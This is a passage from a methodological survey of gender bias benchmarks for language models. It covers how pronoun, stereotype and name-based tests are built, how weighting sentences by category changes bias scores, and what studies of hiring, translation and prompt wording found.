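| GPT-4 | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75% | 67% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 71% | 72% |

All four models chose the male pronoun more often than expected from the human labels, but their ranking by strength of male preference depends on the test set. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest preference on WinoBias and the weakest on the other two sets.

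Open models show a similar tendency. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares masked models with models that predict the next word, trained on the same data, and has them predict the pronouns in Winogender sentences. Both kinds favoured male pronouns, but the masked models chose neutral pronouns more often, and the next-word models chose male pronouns less often as they got larger.

Models also remain sensitive to wording. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* tests five open chat models, including GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 12B, on sentences from the corrected version of Winogender. One is the earlier example of a mechanic who calls a customer. The researchers sometimes added a sentence before it in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her" car will be ready. "Her" refers to the customer and gives no information about the mechanic, but the added sentence made all five models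 more likely to choose "she" for the mechanic.

Without the added sentence, the pronoun choices of four of the five models correlated with how feminine people consider each role, but nearly all of these correlations weakened or disappeared when it was included. Added sentences without pronouns had a smaller effect. Repetition of the last pronoun explained part of the change, but it was not enough to explain the results in 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model.

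Instructions can have a similar effect. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open models for the "word" that comes to mind for a physical attribute such as long hair, and then for the "gendered pronoun". Across several such tasks, changing the prompt moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another in most models, typically from "he" to "they". A test that allows only "he" and "she" would miss much of this shift.

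The evidence on model rankings is more reassuring. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), eight models stayed in mostly the same order when asked about the same statements in five equivalent wordings, with changes concentrated in the middle. The answer still changed at least once for 17.1% of the combinations of model and statement, and each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 points. Some of this was randomness, since asking an identical question three times changed 6.3% of the answers, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings. Using two pairs per stereotype doesn't remove the problem either. When Stepanova and colleagues split their paraphrases into random halves, the two halves' rankings of the stereotypes by strength had a correlation of only about 0.6 to 0.7.

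Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten chat models released between April 2025 and June 2026. They asked each one whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and most conditions had 50 answers per model. These are some of the averages:

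| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Large gender gaps still occur in recent models, and here they disadvantage men. The gap depends on the verb as much as it did in the older experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a gap of 5.5 points for "abuse" and none for "torture", so a tester who wrote only one of these matched pairs would find either an extreme bias or none. Repeating a question 50 times shows how consistently a model answers it, but not how it would answer if the question were worded differently.

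Refusals can also undo the matching. Claude Fable 5 refused 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none of those about abusing a man. Its average for women therefore covers only the 34 it answered.

Reward models, which score the answers of chat models during training, also give inconsistent results on matched pairs. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested five of them in detail on Winogender and StereoSet. The model with the least bias on one set had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on the other, and the five did not all favour the same gender. Across a wider group of 24 models, the correlation between performance on a standard quality benchmark and the size of the gender bias was only −0.09.

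## The view that sentences should be weighted

A tester with an uneven test set can correct the shares when calculating the score, without changing the set. Each sentence gets a weight below 1 if its kind is too common in the set and above 1 if its kind is too rare. The main advantage is that the tester doesn't have to discard any sentences.

BUG, the set of natural sentences described earlier, shows how much this can save. By the rough estimate given there, 100 of its labelled sentences fall into cells of 53, 14, 22 and 11. A tester who wants four equal cells could cut each one to 11 sentences, which leaves 44. With weights, the tester keeps all 100 and gives each sentence 25 divided by the size of its cell, so that every cell counts for 25. A few sentences then count heavily, which costs some precision. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective number,

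effective number = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of sentence i. It gives the number of equally weighted sentences that would produce the same margin of error, if scores vary equally within each cell. Here it is 71, so the weighted score is considerably more precise than one from the 44 sentences that survive the cut.

Weighting also makes the target explicit, because testers have to state what share of each kind of sentence the score represents. Readers who have the results for each kind can then substitute their own shares. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) applies this idea to general tests of language models. Its software labels 839,000 questions from 54 tests by subject and skill, and users state the mix they want. The software selects questions to fit the mix instead of weighting them, but the results still depend on the target. Across four ways of drawing the questions, the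 accuracy of 15 open models shifted by an average of 3.4 points in English. Qwen3-30B ranked first on a mix designed for a legal chatbot, while the larger Qwen3-Next-80B ranked first on a general mix.

### The two halves of GAP

Vid Kocijan, Oana-Maria Camburu and Thomas Lukasiewicz developed a method for choosing weights in *The Gap on GAP*. They applied it to GAP, the Wikipedia pronoun test, which has 2,227 masculine passages and 2,227 feminine ones. One passage reads "Kathleen first appears when Theresa and Myra visit her in a prison", and the system must identify "her" as Kathleen. The candidates have the same gender as the pronoun, so gender doesn't help identify the answer. GAP's bias score is the F1 for feminine pronouns divided by the F1 for masculine ones, so 1 means equal performance.

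The two halves are the same size but differ in difficulty. In *Mind the GAP*, a program that picked a name at random scored 0.90, even though a random choice can't favour men. When the program could choose only between the two names that GAP labels in each passage, it scored 1.06. The feminine passages evidently contained more names besides those two. This may be partly because many of their pronouns refer to film and television characters, and plot summaries tend to mention a lot of people.

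Kocijan and colleagues marked every personal name in the 2,000 passages of GAP's test portion and confirmed the difference:

| Average per passage | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| Personal names | 5.55 | 6.30 |
| Position of the right name, where 1 is the name nearest the pronoun | 1.86 | 2.32 |

They also replaced F1 with accuracy. GAP labels only Kathleen and Theresa as candidates in the example, so F1 gives an extra penalty to a system that answers "Theresa" but not to one that answers "Myra", though both are equally wrong. Weighting also requires a score that adds up sentence by sentence, which accuracy does and F1 doesn't. Weighting therefore can't correct the F1-based ΔG used in translation tests, but it could correct ΔR, since recall is accuracy within one gender.

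### Finding the weights

Suppose a system is right in 80% of passages with few names and 50% of passages with many, for men and women alike. The masculine half of a test has 60 passages with few names and 40 with many, and the feminine half has 40 and 60. The system's accuracy is then 68% for men and 62% for women, a ratio of 0.91. The tester can correct this by giving each passage in a group of 60 a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each passage in a group of 40 a weight of 50/40, or 1.25. Each group then counts as 50 passages, so accuracy is 65% for both men and women, and the ratio is 1.

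GAP is harder because a passage belongs to two groups at once, one for its number of names and one for the position of the right name. Kocijan and colleagues require the weights to meet four conditions:

- The masculine and feminine weights have the same total.
- Within every group, such as passages with exactly four names, the masculine and feminine weights also have the same total.
- The average weight is 1.
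- No weight is negative, since a negative weight would reward wrong answers.

Many sets of weights can satisfy these conditions, and some would do harm. If the heaviest masculine passages all happened to be about sport, for example, a system that handles sports articles well would suddenly look better on men. The theorem in *The Gap on GAP* deals with side effects like this without assuming anything about which passages a system gets right. For a system with k right answers in one half, weighting distorts the accuracy most if those answers are the k heaviest passages or the k lightest. The theorem adds up these worst cases for every possible k and shows that the total is smallest when the weights minimize

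Σ max(wᵢ, wⱼ)

over all pairs of passages in the same half. In practice, this keeps the weights as close to equal as the four conditions allow. The guarantee covers only the damage that the correction itself might do. It doesn't remove differences between the halves that nobody has labelled, so it can't establish that the remaining gap is gender bias.

Each maximum becomes an extra variable that must be at least as large as both weights in the pair. Every condition is then linear, so standard linear programming software finds the solution.

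Discarding passages to balance GAP would leave 75% of them if the tester balanced only the number of names, or only the position of the right name. Balancing both would leave less than 70%, and balancing each further property would probably remove more. The weighting gave a weight of zero to fewer than 1% of the passages, and many of those were family trees or cast lists.

Weighting makes some passages very influential. Few masculine passages have a long list of names or a distant right answer, so those few get large weights to balance the more numerous feminine ones. The ten largest weights averaged 6.29, and one was 9.72. Kocijan and colleagues therefore recommend a trimmed version, which leaves out passages with more than 15 names or with the right name in fifth place or further. It keeps 1,670 of the 2,000 passages and lowers the average of the ten largest weights to 3.3, although one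 is still 7.68.

### What weighting did to the GAP scores

Programs that follow a fixed rule and ignore gender should score 1. With accuracy in place of F1, they scored as follows:

| Rule | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a name at random | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Choose the nearest name | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Choose the second nearest | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Choose the third nearest | 1.35 | 1.01 |

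This is a good check on the arithmetic but weak evidence for the method, because the weights equalize exactly the properties these rules depend on. When the rules used names identified by software, which makes mistakes, the weighted scores ranged from 0.96 to 1.15.

Kocijan and colleagues also re-tested 16 real systems, and the ratios hardly changed. The largest change was 0.03, from 0.93 to 0.90, for a version of BERT trained on an extra collection of pronoun problems. Judging by the rounded figures, the ratio fell for eight systems, rose for two and stayed the same for six. If the extra names had been lowering these systems' scores on feminine pronouns, the correction should have raised their ratios. It rarely did, so these two properties don't explain why most of the systems did worse on feminine pronouns.

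The same researchers later matched passages instead of weighting them. In *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) took passages from 1,575 books of fiction and swapped the gender of everyone in them. *The Gap on GAP* had rejected swapping for Wikipedia because it would produce false statements about historical figures, which matters much less in fiction. The figures below are SpanBERT-large's accuracy on masculine passages minus its accuracy on feminine ones.

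| Test | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| GAP | +5.3 |
| Fiction, original passages only | −3.2 |
| Fiction, matched passages | +1.9 |

The unmatched fiction suggests that the system favours women, but the matched version of the same passages suggests the opposite. Matching removes differences that no one has thought to label, which weighting can't do. But it left Xie and colleagues with only 1,002 of the 2,585 original passages, after they removed those that failed the checks and balanced the rest by gender.

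Weighting changed SpanBERT-large's ratio on GAP only from 0.94 to 0.93. The larger gap on GAP must therefore come from something else, such as the difference between encyclopedia articles and novels, or a property that Kocijan and colleagues didn't label.

### How StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs got their shares

In GAP, the researchers at least chose equal numbers of men and women, but in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the shares of different gender stereotypes depended largely on what crowdworkers happened to write.

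For *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), workers in the United States received a term such as "girl" and wrote a sentence with three ways to fill a blank. In "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", "soft" fits the stereotype, "determined" goes against it, and "fish" tests whether the model prefers sense to nonsense. Five other workers checked each item, and 83% of the items passed. For *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020), workers wrote a sentence about a disadvantaged group and then changed only the words that identify the group. They received a $1 bonus for every four examples that covered four different types of bias, because otherwise they didn't cover all the types. Of the 1,508 pairs, 262 concern gender. Neither paper describes a quota for professions, personality or appearance within the gender sentences.

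Both tests remain influential. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) calls StereoSet a foundational work on stereotypes in large language models.

Their original scores already contain a choice of weights. CrowS-Pairs counts every pair equally. StereoSet calculates a percentage for each term and then averages the terms, so a term with few sentences counts as much as one with many. Changing such a choice can alter the comparison between models. In 85.5% of the CrowS-Pairs examples, the sentence about the disadvantaged group expresses a stereotype, and in the rest it violates one. Nangia and colleagues report these scores for two models, over all nine types of bias:

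| Model | Expresses a stereotype | Violates a stereotype | All pairs | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61.1 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 59.0 |
| RoBERTa | 66.3 | 51.4 | 64.1 | 58.9 |

With the original shares, RoBERTa looks clearly more biased than BERT. If the two kinds of example count equally, as in the last column, the difference disappears.

### Equal weights for four kinds of stereotype

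Zakizadeh and Pilehvar first corrected the test sentences. The two tests had a total of 462 gender sentences, many of them faulty. In "Her mother was very nurturing/masculine", for example, the two versions differ in the trait instead of the gender. They replaced this with two pairs, one contrasting a nurturing mother with a nurturing father and the other a masculine father with a masculine mother. They also removed sentences unrelated to gender, such as one contrasting a young grandfather with an old one. This left 410 sentences, 187 from CrowS-Pairs and 223 from StereoSet.

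They then sorted the sentences into four categories adapted from social psychology. The number of sentences in each category is calculated from the published shares. The last column gives the rank correlation between the two tests when only sentences in that category are counted.

| Category | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles and behaviours | 53.5% (100) | 22.0% (49) | 0.303 |
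| Attitudes and beliefs | 34.8% (65) | 43.5% (97) | 0.477 |
| Personality traits | 7.0% (13) | 22.9% (51) | 0.787 |
| Physical characteristics | 4.8% (9) | 11.7% (26) | 0.511 |

Suppose a model has a preference score of 50 on roles and behaviours and 70 on everything else. With the category shares in CrowS-Pairs, it scores 0.535 × 50 + 0.465 × 70, or 59.3. With the shares in StereoSet it scores 65.6, and with equal weights for the four categories it scores 65. The model looks 6.3 points less biased on CrowS-Pairs than on StereoSet only because CrowS-Pairs has a larger share of sentences about roles and behaviours.

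Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found differences of this kind in real models. They list scores for 19 variants of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, most of them modified to reduce bias. Equal weights raised the CrowS-Pairs scores of 18 variants. Across all 19, the average CrowS-Pairs score rose by about 4 points and the average StereoSet score fell by about one. The average difference between the two tests shrank from 7.7 points to 2.8. RoBERTa-base had one of the largest changes, from 60.33 to 70.01 on CrowS-Pairs.

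The rank correlation between the tests was 0.325 with the original sentences, 0.447 after the repairs and 0.667 after the weighting. A variant of the scoring method, which handles words split into several pieces differently, gave lower figures but a similar rise, from 0.346 to 0.571.

Weights can also change the verdict on an attempt to reduce bias. One version of RoBERTa-base had further training with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. These are its scores beside those of the unmodified model:

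| Test | Unmodified | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, original shares | 60.33 | 60.11 |
| CrowS-Pairs, equal weights | 70.01 | 58.96 |
| StereoSet, original shares | 69.23 | 65.73 |
| StereoSet, equal weights | 66.50 | 65.05 |

On CrowS-Pairs, dropout did not appear to reduce bias with the original shares, but with equal weights it appeared to remove more than half of the bias, measured as the distance from 50. On StereoSet, dropout appeared to reduce bias modestly before weighting and by less after it. Equal weights therefore widened the gap between the two tests' estimates of dropout's effect.

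### What the higher agreement is worth

Agreement between two tests doesn't establish that either measures gender bias well, because a fault they share could make them agree. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs both contain stereotypes that American crowdworkers wrote, and Zakizadeh and Pilehvar repaired and scored both tests in the same way.

The correlation could also have risen because weighting gave more influence to the categories on which the tests already agreed. In CrowS-Pairs, equal weighting raises the share of personality traits, which have the highest correlation, from 7% to 25%. It more than halves the share of roles and behaviours, which have the lowest correlation (0.303, not statistically significant at p = 0.19). Roles and behaviours include occupations, so the study offers the least support for weighting where most tests of gender bias would need it. A shortage of sentences is unlikely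 to be the main reason for the low correlation, because this is by far the largest category in CrowS-Pairs. The category also covers housework and outdoor activities, and weighting whole categories doesn't correct for differences between tests in the mix of topics within a category.

The 19 variants come from only four base models, so they provide much less evidence than 19 independent models would. The four unmodified models were already in the same order on both tests before the weighting, apart from a tie on StereoSet, and they stayed in that order afterwards. The improvement therefore depends on the modified versions. Even if all the variants were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the two correlations would overlap a good deal, running from roughly 0.01 to 0.74 for the first and from 0.32 to 0.86 for the second.

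The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The 19 listed pairs of scores give correlations of about 0.60 and 0.78, both higher than the reported ones, and most of the reported p-values fit a sample of 20 variants. A variant missing from the list could explain this. The rise is similar in the reported and recalculated correlations, but their exact size is uncertain.

Small categories are a more basic problem. CrowS-Pairs has 9 sentences about physical characteristics and 100 about roles and behaviours, so equal weighting makes each physical sentence count about 11 times as much as each sentence about roles. If a model changes its preference on one physical sentence, its total moves by 2.8 points. Equal weighting also reduces the effective number of sentences from 187 to 75, by the formula at the start of the section, and increases the margin of error for a model near 50 from about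 7 points to about 11. StereoSet's shares are more even, so its effective number falls less, from 223 to 180. But its listed unweighted scores are all whole multiples of 1/143, which suggests they cover only 143 sentences.

Kumar gives the formula σ√(2/(πn)) for how far the average change over n test items is from zero by chance when there is no real change, where σ is the standard deviation of the changes. Kumar measured a σ of 0.20 for reworded items, on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a chance difference of about 0.016 for 100 items and 0.053 for 9. Rewording alone could thus shift a model's score on nine physical sentences by about 5 points on a 100-point scale.

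The same difficulty arose in *PowerBench* (2026), which weighted 24 language models by how much people use them. One model, GPT-5.6-Luna, dominated so heavily that the effective number of models was only 5.3. Repeating the analysis without that model raised the effective number to 12.4, and several of the main results held. Testers who weight sentences could repeat their analysis without the heaviest category and report whether the conclusion holds.

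Weights also magnify errors in the labels. A single expert, one of the two researchers, assigned all 410 sentences to categories. In doubtful cases, the expert followed a rule of choosing roles over attitudes, and attitudes over personality. The opposite rule would have produced different shares and therefore different weights. The boundaries between categories are not obvious. For example, the claim that women are too emotional to be good scientists counts as an attitude, although it names a profession. Weighting also cannot compensate for a category that has no sentences in the test.

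### Choosing the target shares

Weighting categories equally is also a choice. Giving each of four categories a quarter of the score counts stereotypes about appearance as much as stereotypes about work, which may suit a general survey but makes little sense for testing software that screens job applicants. The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the categories. If the tester split roles and behaviours into two categories, one for occupations and one for everything else, equal weights would give them 40% of the score together instead of 25%. The model that scored 50 on roles and behaviours and 70 on the other categories would then score 62 instead of 65.

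The target can determine whether a model counts as biased. In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) compared how strongly models associate 225 US professions with men and women. They measured bias as the distance from a target split, which was either even for every profession or matched the profession's actual split in the 2024 US workforce. Women make up 92% of dental assistants, so a model that associates the job equally with men and women has a bias of 0 against the even target and about 0.21 against the workforce target. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models showed no bias against the even target but notable bias against the workforce target.

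A tester has to choose both this target, which is what a model should produce, and the weights, which are how much each sentence counts. Shrestha and Srinivasan average over professions, so a job with 50,000 workers counts as much as one with millions. Weighting by the number of workers would describe the typical worker instead of the typical profession, and both approaches are valid.

If one model has a lower preference score than another in every category, it has a lower total under any set of weights. When the order depends on the weights, a tester can calculate where it changes. The model with 50 on roles and 70 elsewhere has a lower total than one that scores 62 in every category whenever roles make up more than 40% of the score. It therefore looks less biased with the shares in CrowS-Pairs and more biased with those in StereoSet. If the tester reports the 40% threshold, readers can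 decide whether roles should count for more than that in their own use.

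## Whether names and professions measure the same thing

Many test sets combine sentences about named people with sentences about professions. If the two kinds of sentence measure different biases, changing the share of each will change the total score even when the model stays the same. Weights can correct for the shares, but the total would still be hard to interpret.

In "Shelly is a nurse", the name indicates that the person is probably a woman. The profession doesn't specify a gender, but readers associate it with women. Klein and colleagues separate these roles in their Dutch sentences, where a word such as "vrouw" (woman) specifies the gender and they test the profession. The roles can still overlap, because Dutch profession words ending in "-ster" refer only to women and so both specify a gender and suggest one.

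Changing "Shelly" to "James" tests how a model treats men and women in the same job. To find out whether the model follows stereotypes, the tester also has to change the job. Suppose a model favours men by g points in general, and by s points more in stereotypically male professions and s points less in stereotypically female ones. Then

gap between male and female names = g + s in a male profession, and g − s in a female profession

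With equal numbers of stereotypically male and female professions, the average of the two gaps is the gender gap g (ΔG), and half their difference is the stereotype gap s (ΔS). A test that swaps names in only one profession can't separate g from s.

A single score that averages over name and profession sentences depends on the share of each. A model that picks the stereotypical sentence in 40% of the name pairs and 70% of the profession pairs scores 47.5% if the test has three name pairs for every profession pair, and 62.5% if it has three profession pairs for every name pair.

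### Tests that vary only the name

Recent models can have a clear gender gap and almost no stereotype gap. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared under twelve men's and twelve women's first names, always with the surname Sato. On a ten-point scale, the models scored résumés with women's names 0.16 points higher on average.

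The models evaluated every applicant for one job the researchers treated as high-status and one they treated as clerical. The figures below are the women's average advantage divided by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs.

| Job | Women's advantage |
|---|---|
| Finance manager | 0.21 |
| Doctor | 0.22 |
| Nurse | 0.17 |
| Secretary | 0.26 |

The models favoured women by an average of about 0.21 in the first two jobs, which men dominate, and 0.22 in the other two. A test of job stereotypes alone would therefore have missed most of the bias.

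The women's advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the names. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the men's and women's résumés were then identical, so any remaining difference had to be noise.

The direction of the gap also varies between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often thirteen models accepted male and female applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted men more often, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten models favoured women, by margins ranging from 0.18 points (Gemma 4 31B) to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had no significant gap.

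Other studies found that names had little or no effect. *It's How You Ask* (2026) added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name, which barely changed the outcomes. Wording associated with women or men had more effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran with applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Whether the model rated or ranked the applicants mattered about as much as who the applicants were.

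A null result can also come from the composition of the test. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, asked 14 models how likeable six fictional employees were. They then swapped each employee's gender, so that Dominic Reyes became Dominique Reyes and "he" became "she". The average rating was 4.22 for the original profiles and 4.21 for the swapped ones. But both sets had equal numbers of men and women. If every model had rated women a full point higher, both averages would have risen equally and the comparison would still have shown no difference.

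Their second test avoids this problem by keeping the name Alex Wilson and changing only the pronouns. The average ratings were 5.39 with "he", 5.28 with "she" and 5.32 with "they", and the differences were not significant. But the test used only one profile, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of people.

Names and pronouns can also produce gaps of different sizes. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested older models on 120 résumés, first with gendered names and then with neutral names followed by pronouns, such as "(she/her)". With Llama 2 7B and Mistral, the gap between men's and women's suggested pay was about twice as large with pronouns. This may be because a pronoun indicates gender more clearly than a name does. But few applicants print their pronouns on a résumé, so the presence of pronouns may also have affected the models' suggestions.

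### Tests that vary only the profession

A tester can instead state the profession and let the model supply the name. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), for example, gives models a profession or an academic field and asks for a suitable Persian or English name. The tester then has to decide which gender the name indicates.

In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024) compared the pronouns and first names that four models gave for the same 45 professions. In three separate tasks, the models completed a sentence with a pronoun, chose the more likely of two sentences that differed only in the pronoun, and listed ten first names for a person in the profession.

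The researchers plotted the share of women in each model's answers against the share of women in the US workforce. A slope of 1 means the model's share rises by one percentage point for each percentage point in the real share, and a slope of 0 means the profession makes no difference to the model's share.

| Model | Completing with a pronoun | Choosing a sentence | Listing names |
|---|---|---|---|
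| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

For a profession that is 90% female, the fitted line for GPT-4o gives 71% women when the model completes a sentence and 51% when it lists names. GPT-4o therefore appears to follow job stereotypes much more closely when it completes sentences.

The difference comes partly from the task and the scoring, not only from the use of names. A request for ten names encourages a mixed list, while a sentence has room for only one pronoun. The scoring also moved the results for names closer to an even split, because Döll and colleagues counted each unisex name as half male and half female. They treated a name as unisex if less than 95% of the people who have it are of one gender.

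### Replacing the names in translated sentences

Names can cause a further problem when a test set is translated. Translators often keep an English name and spell it in the local script, and a model may rarely have seen that spelling. In *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages*, Masahiro Kaneko and three colleagues tested how much this matters.

Native speakers first translated the 262 gender pairs of CrowS-Pairs into Japanese and Russian. The researchers then replaced the English names with native ones of the same gender, chosen at random from the ten most popular for each. "Shelly is a nurse", for example, became "Misaki is a nurse" in Japanese. These are the preference scores before and after the change:

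| Model | English names | Native names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, base, word pieces | 52.67 | 52.29 | −0.38 |
| Japanese, large, word pieces | 56.87 | 54.58 | −2.29 |
| Japanese, base, characters | 48.47 | 48.47 | 0.00 |
| Japanese, large, characters | 55.73 | 53.44 | −2.29 |
| Russian, Wikipedia and news | 46.95 | 47.33 | +0.38 |
| Russian, subtitles and social media | 48.85 | 48.09 | −0.76 |

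No score crossed 50, and Kaneko and colleagues conclude that a tester can keep the transliterated names and still measure bias reasonably well.

The changes look less negligible next to the size of the bias. Each of the 262 pairs is worth 0.38 points, so a change of 2.29 points is a net change of six pairs. The large word-piece model preferred the stereotypical sentence in 149 pairs with English names and 143 with native ones, where 131 would mean no preference. The difference of six pairs is a third of the 18-pair excess measured with English names.

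Many CrowS-Pairs sentences also identify people with words such as "he" or "woman", and changing names can't affect those pairs, which dilutes the measured effect of names. For instance, if 60 pairs contained a name, a net change of six pairs would be 10% of them. Measured bias could therefore change more on a test set with a larger share of names.

The researchers replaced one name with another of the same gender, so their results can help show whether a name's origin matters, but not whether sentences with names can substitute for sentences about professions.

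### Filling templates with professions

The same paper reports much larger differences when the sentences contain professions but no first names. Kaneko and colleagues took 644 Japanese and 154 Russian professions from Wikipedia and inserted them into two short templates per language, making sentences such as "He is a doctor". They indicated gender with five pairs of words: he and she, man and woman, father and mother, brother and sister, and uncle and aunt.

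| Model | Translated CrowS-Pairs | Profession templates |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, base, word pieces | 52.67 | 88.31 |
| Japanese, large, word pieces | 56.87 | 82.13 |
| Japanese, base, characters | 48.47 | 64.63 |
| Japanese, large, characters | 55.73 | 45.40 |
| Russian, Wikipedia and news | 46.95 | 34.87 |
| Russian, subtitles and social media | 48.85 | 63.51 |

The first model appears almost neutral on the translated sentences and extremely biased on the templates. The paper attributes such differences to the artificial wording, which it says often exaggerates gender bias. But the templates also differ from CrowS-Pairs in subject. All of them are about professions, while CrowS-Pairs also covers personality, attitudes and appearance. The 35.64-point difference is therefore

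effect of the wording + effect of the professions + effect of the gender words

plus any interaction between them. One difference can't determine all these effects. A model might associate professions strongly with gender in any wording, or prefer the masculine version of any short sentence, and either could produce a score of 88.

A tester could separate the effect of wording from the effect of subject by scoring two more groups of sentences, the CrowS-Pairs sentences about professions and templates about other traits, such as "He is emotional". If templates scored far higher for both subjects, wording would be the more likely cause, whereas if professions scored far higher in both kinds of wording, subject would be the more likely cause. All four groups would need the same gender words, because "uncle" and "aunt" may give different results from "he" and "she".

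The two columns may also be on different scales. The description of the templates includes no step that labels each profession as stereotypically male or female, so the template score may count how often the masculine sentence scores higher. Kaneko and colleagues say that the template scores aren't directly comparable with the others. The scores are still a reason not to add hundreds of profession templates to a set of natural sentences and report one total.

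### Names, professions and other words in ProText

*ProText*, the set of 640 short texts described earlier, keeps the kinds of words for people apart. It has 200 texts about people with names, 180 about people identified by occupation, 130 with titles such as "Mrs." and 130 with family words such as "husband". The names and occupations divide as follows:

| | Stereotypically male | Stereotypically female | Neutral or ambiguous |
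|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Occupations | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A stereotypically male occupation can appear with "she", but a male name never does, because the writers found such combinations confusing. The texts about names therefore can't show whether a model accepts a pronoun that goes against the name's usual gender.

When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the texts, they assigned a wrong or unstated gender least often to people identified by occupation and most often to people identified by titles or family words. Kotek and colleagues suggest that developers have reduced the problem mainly for occupations, which are the most common subject of gender bias tests. If so, a test that uses only professions will underestimate recent models' bias with other words.

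The models made fewer of these errors with ambiguous words, which make up 60% of the names in *ProText* but only a third of the occupations. This should have lowered the error rate for names, yet it was still higher than the rate for occupations, so the difference might be larger if the shares were equal. A smaller imbalance works in the opposite direction, because errors were rare in texts containing "he" or "she", and 55% of the name texts contain neither, compared with 50% of the occupation texts.

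The difference also depends partly on what counts as an error. One text refers to Mrs. Thompson as "they", and GPT-4o changes this to "she". *ProText* counts the change as misgendering because the text uses "they". But "Mrs." is much stronger evidence of gender than "nurse" is, so the model may have relied on the title rather than a stereotype.

### How well a name indicates gender

A test that treats a name as certain evidence of gender will underestimate a gap if the model is less certain. Suppose a model takes a share r of the names to be the gender on their label, and the rest to be the other gender. Then

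measured gap = (2r − 1) × actual gap

A 10-point gap shrinks to 9 points if r is 95%, and to 6 if r is 80%. For common names, the loss is probably small. When *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) asked four models whether each name on its list was a man's or a woman's, the models gave the expected answer for 98% to 100% of the names. But a direct question forces the model to choose, and the same model may make little use of the name in an ordinary task.

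Less common names are harder to label. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviews the problems with inferring gender or race from names. It cites a study that compared the results of tools that do this with what nearly 20,000 authors said about themselves. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. If 60% of people with a name are female and the tester labels everyone with that name female, the label is wrong for 40% of them. Leaving out uncertain names changes who is represented in the test. For example, many Chinese names lose their gender association when written in the Latin alphabet, so a strict cutoff would remove them more often than English names.

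Some of this criticism applies less to language model tests, because a fictional Shelly has no actual gender for the tester to misidentify, and the tester wants to know what the model associates with the name. Gautam and colleagues accept studies of such associations. But they consider it only marginally acceptable to draw broader conclusions about gender bias from invented people, because this reinforces the idea that a name reveals a person's gender.

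Jean, like Andrea, is a man's name in some countries and a woman's name in others. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) describes it as a woman's name in English and a man's name in French, while *ProText* lists it as neutral. *ImplicitBBQ* replaces names with characteristics associated with a group, but these, like names, only suggest the group.

A name can also convey class or ancestry, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out. In Germany, for example, people associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. If the male and female names in a test differ in the class or ancestry they convey, that difference would confound the gender gap.

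In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) estimated several of these effects separately. They asked five small open models which of two first names better fitted a sentence such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025". The names came from lists of popular US baby names from the 1980s and the 2010s. The table gives each property's effect on the choice in log-odds. A positive number means the property made the model more likely to choose a name.

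| Model | Male | Older | More popular | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | −0.44 | +0.64 | +0.58 | +0.18 |
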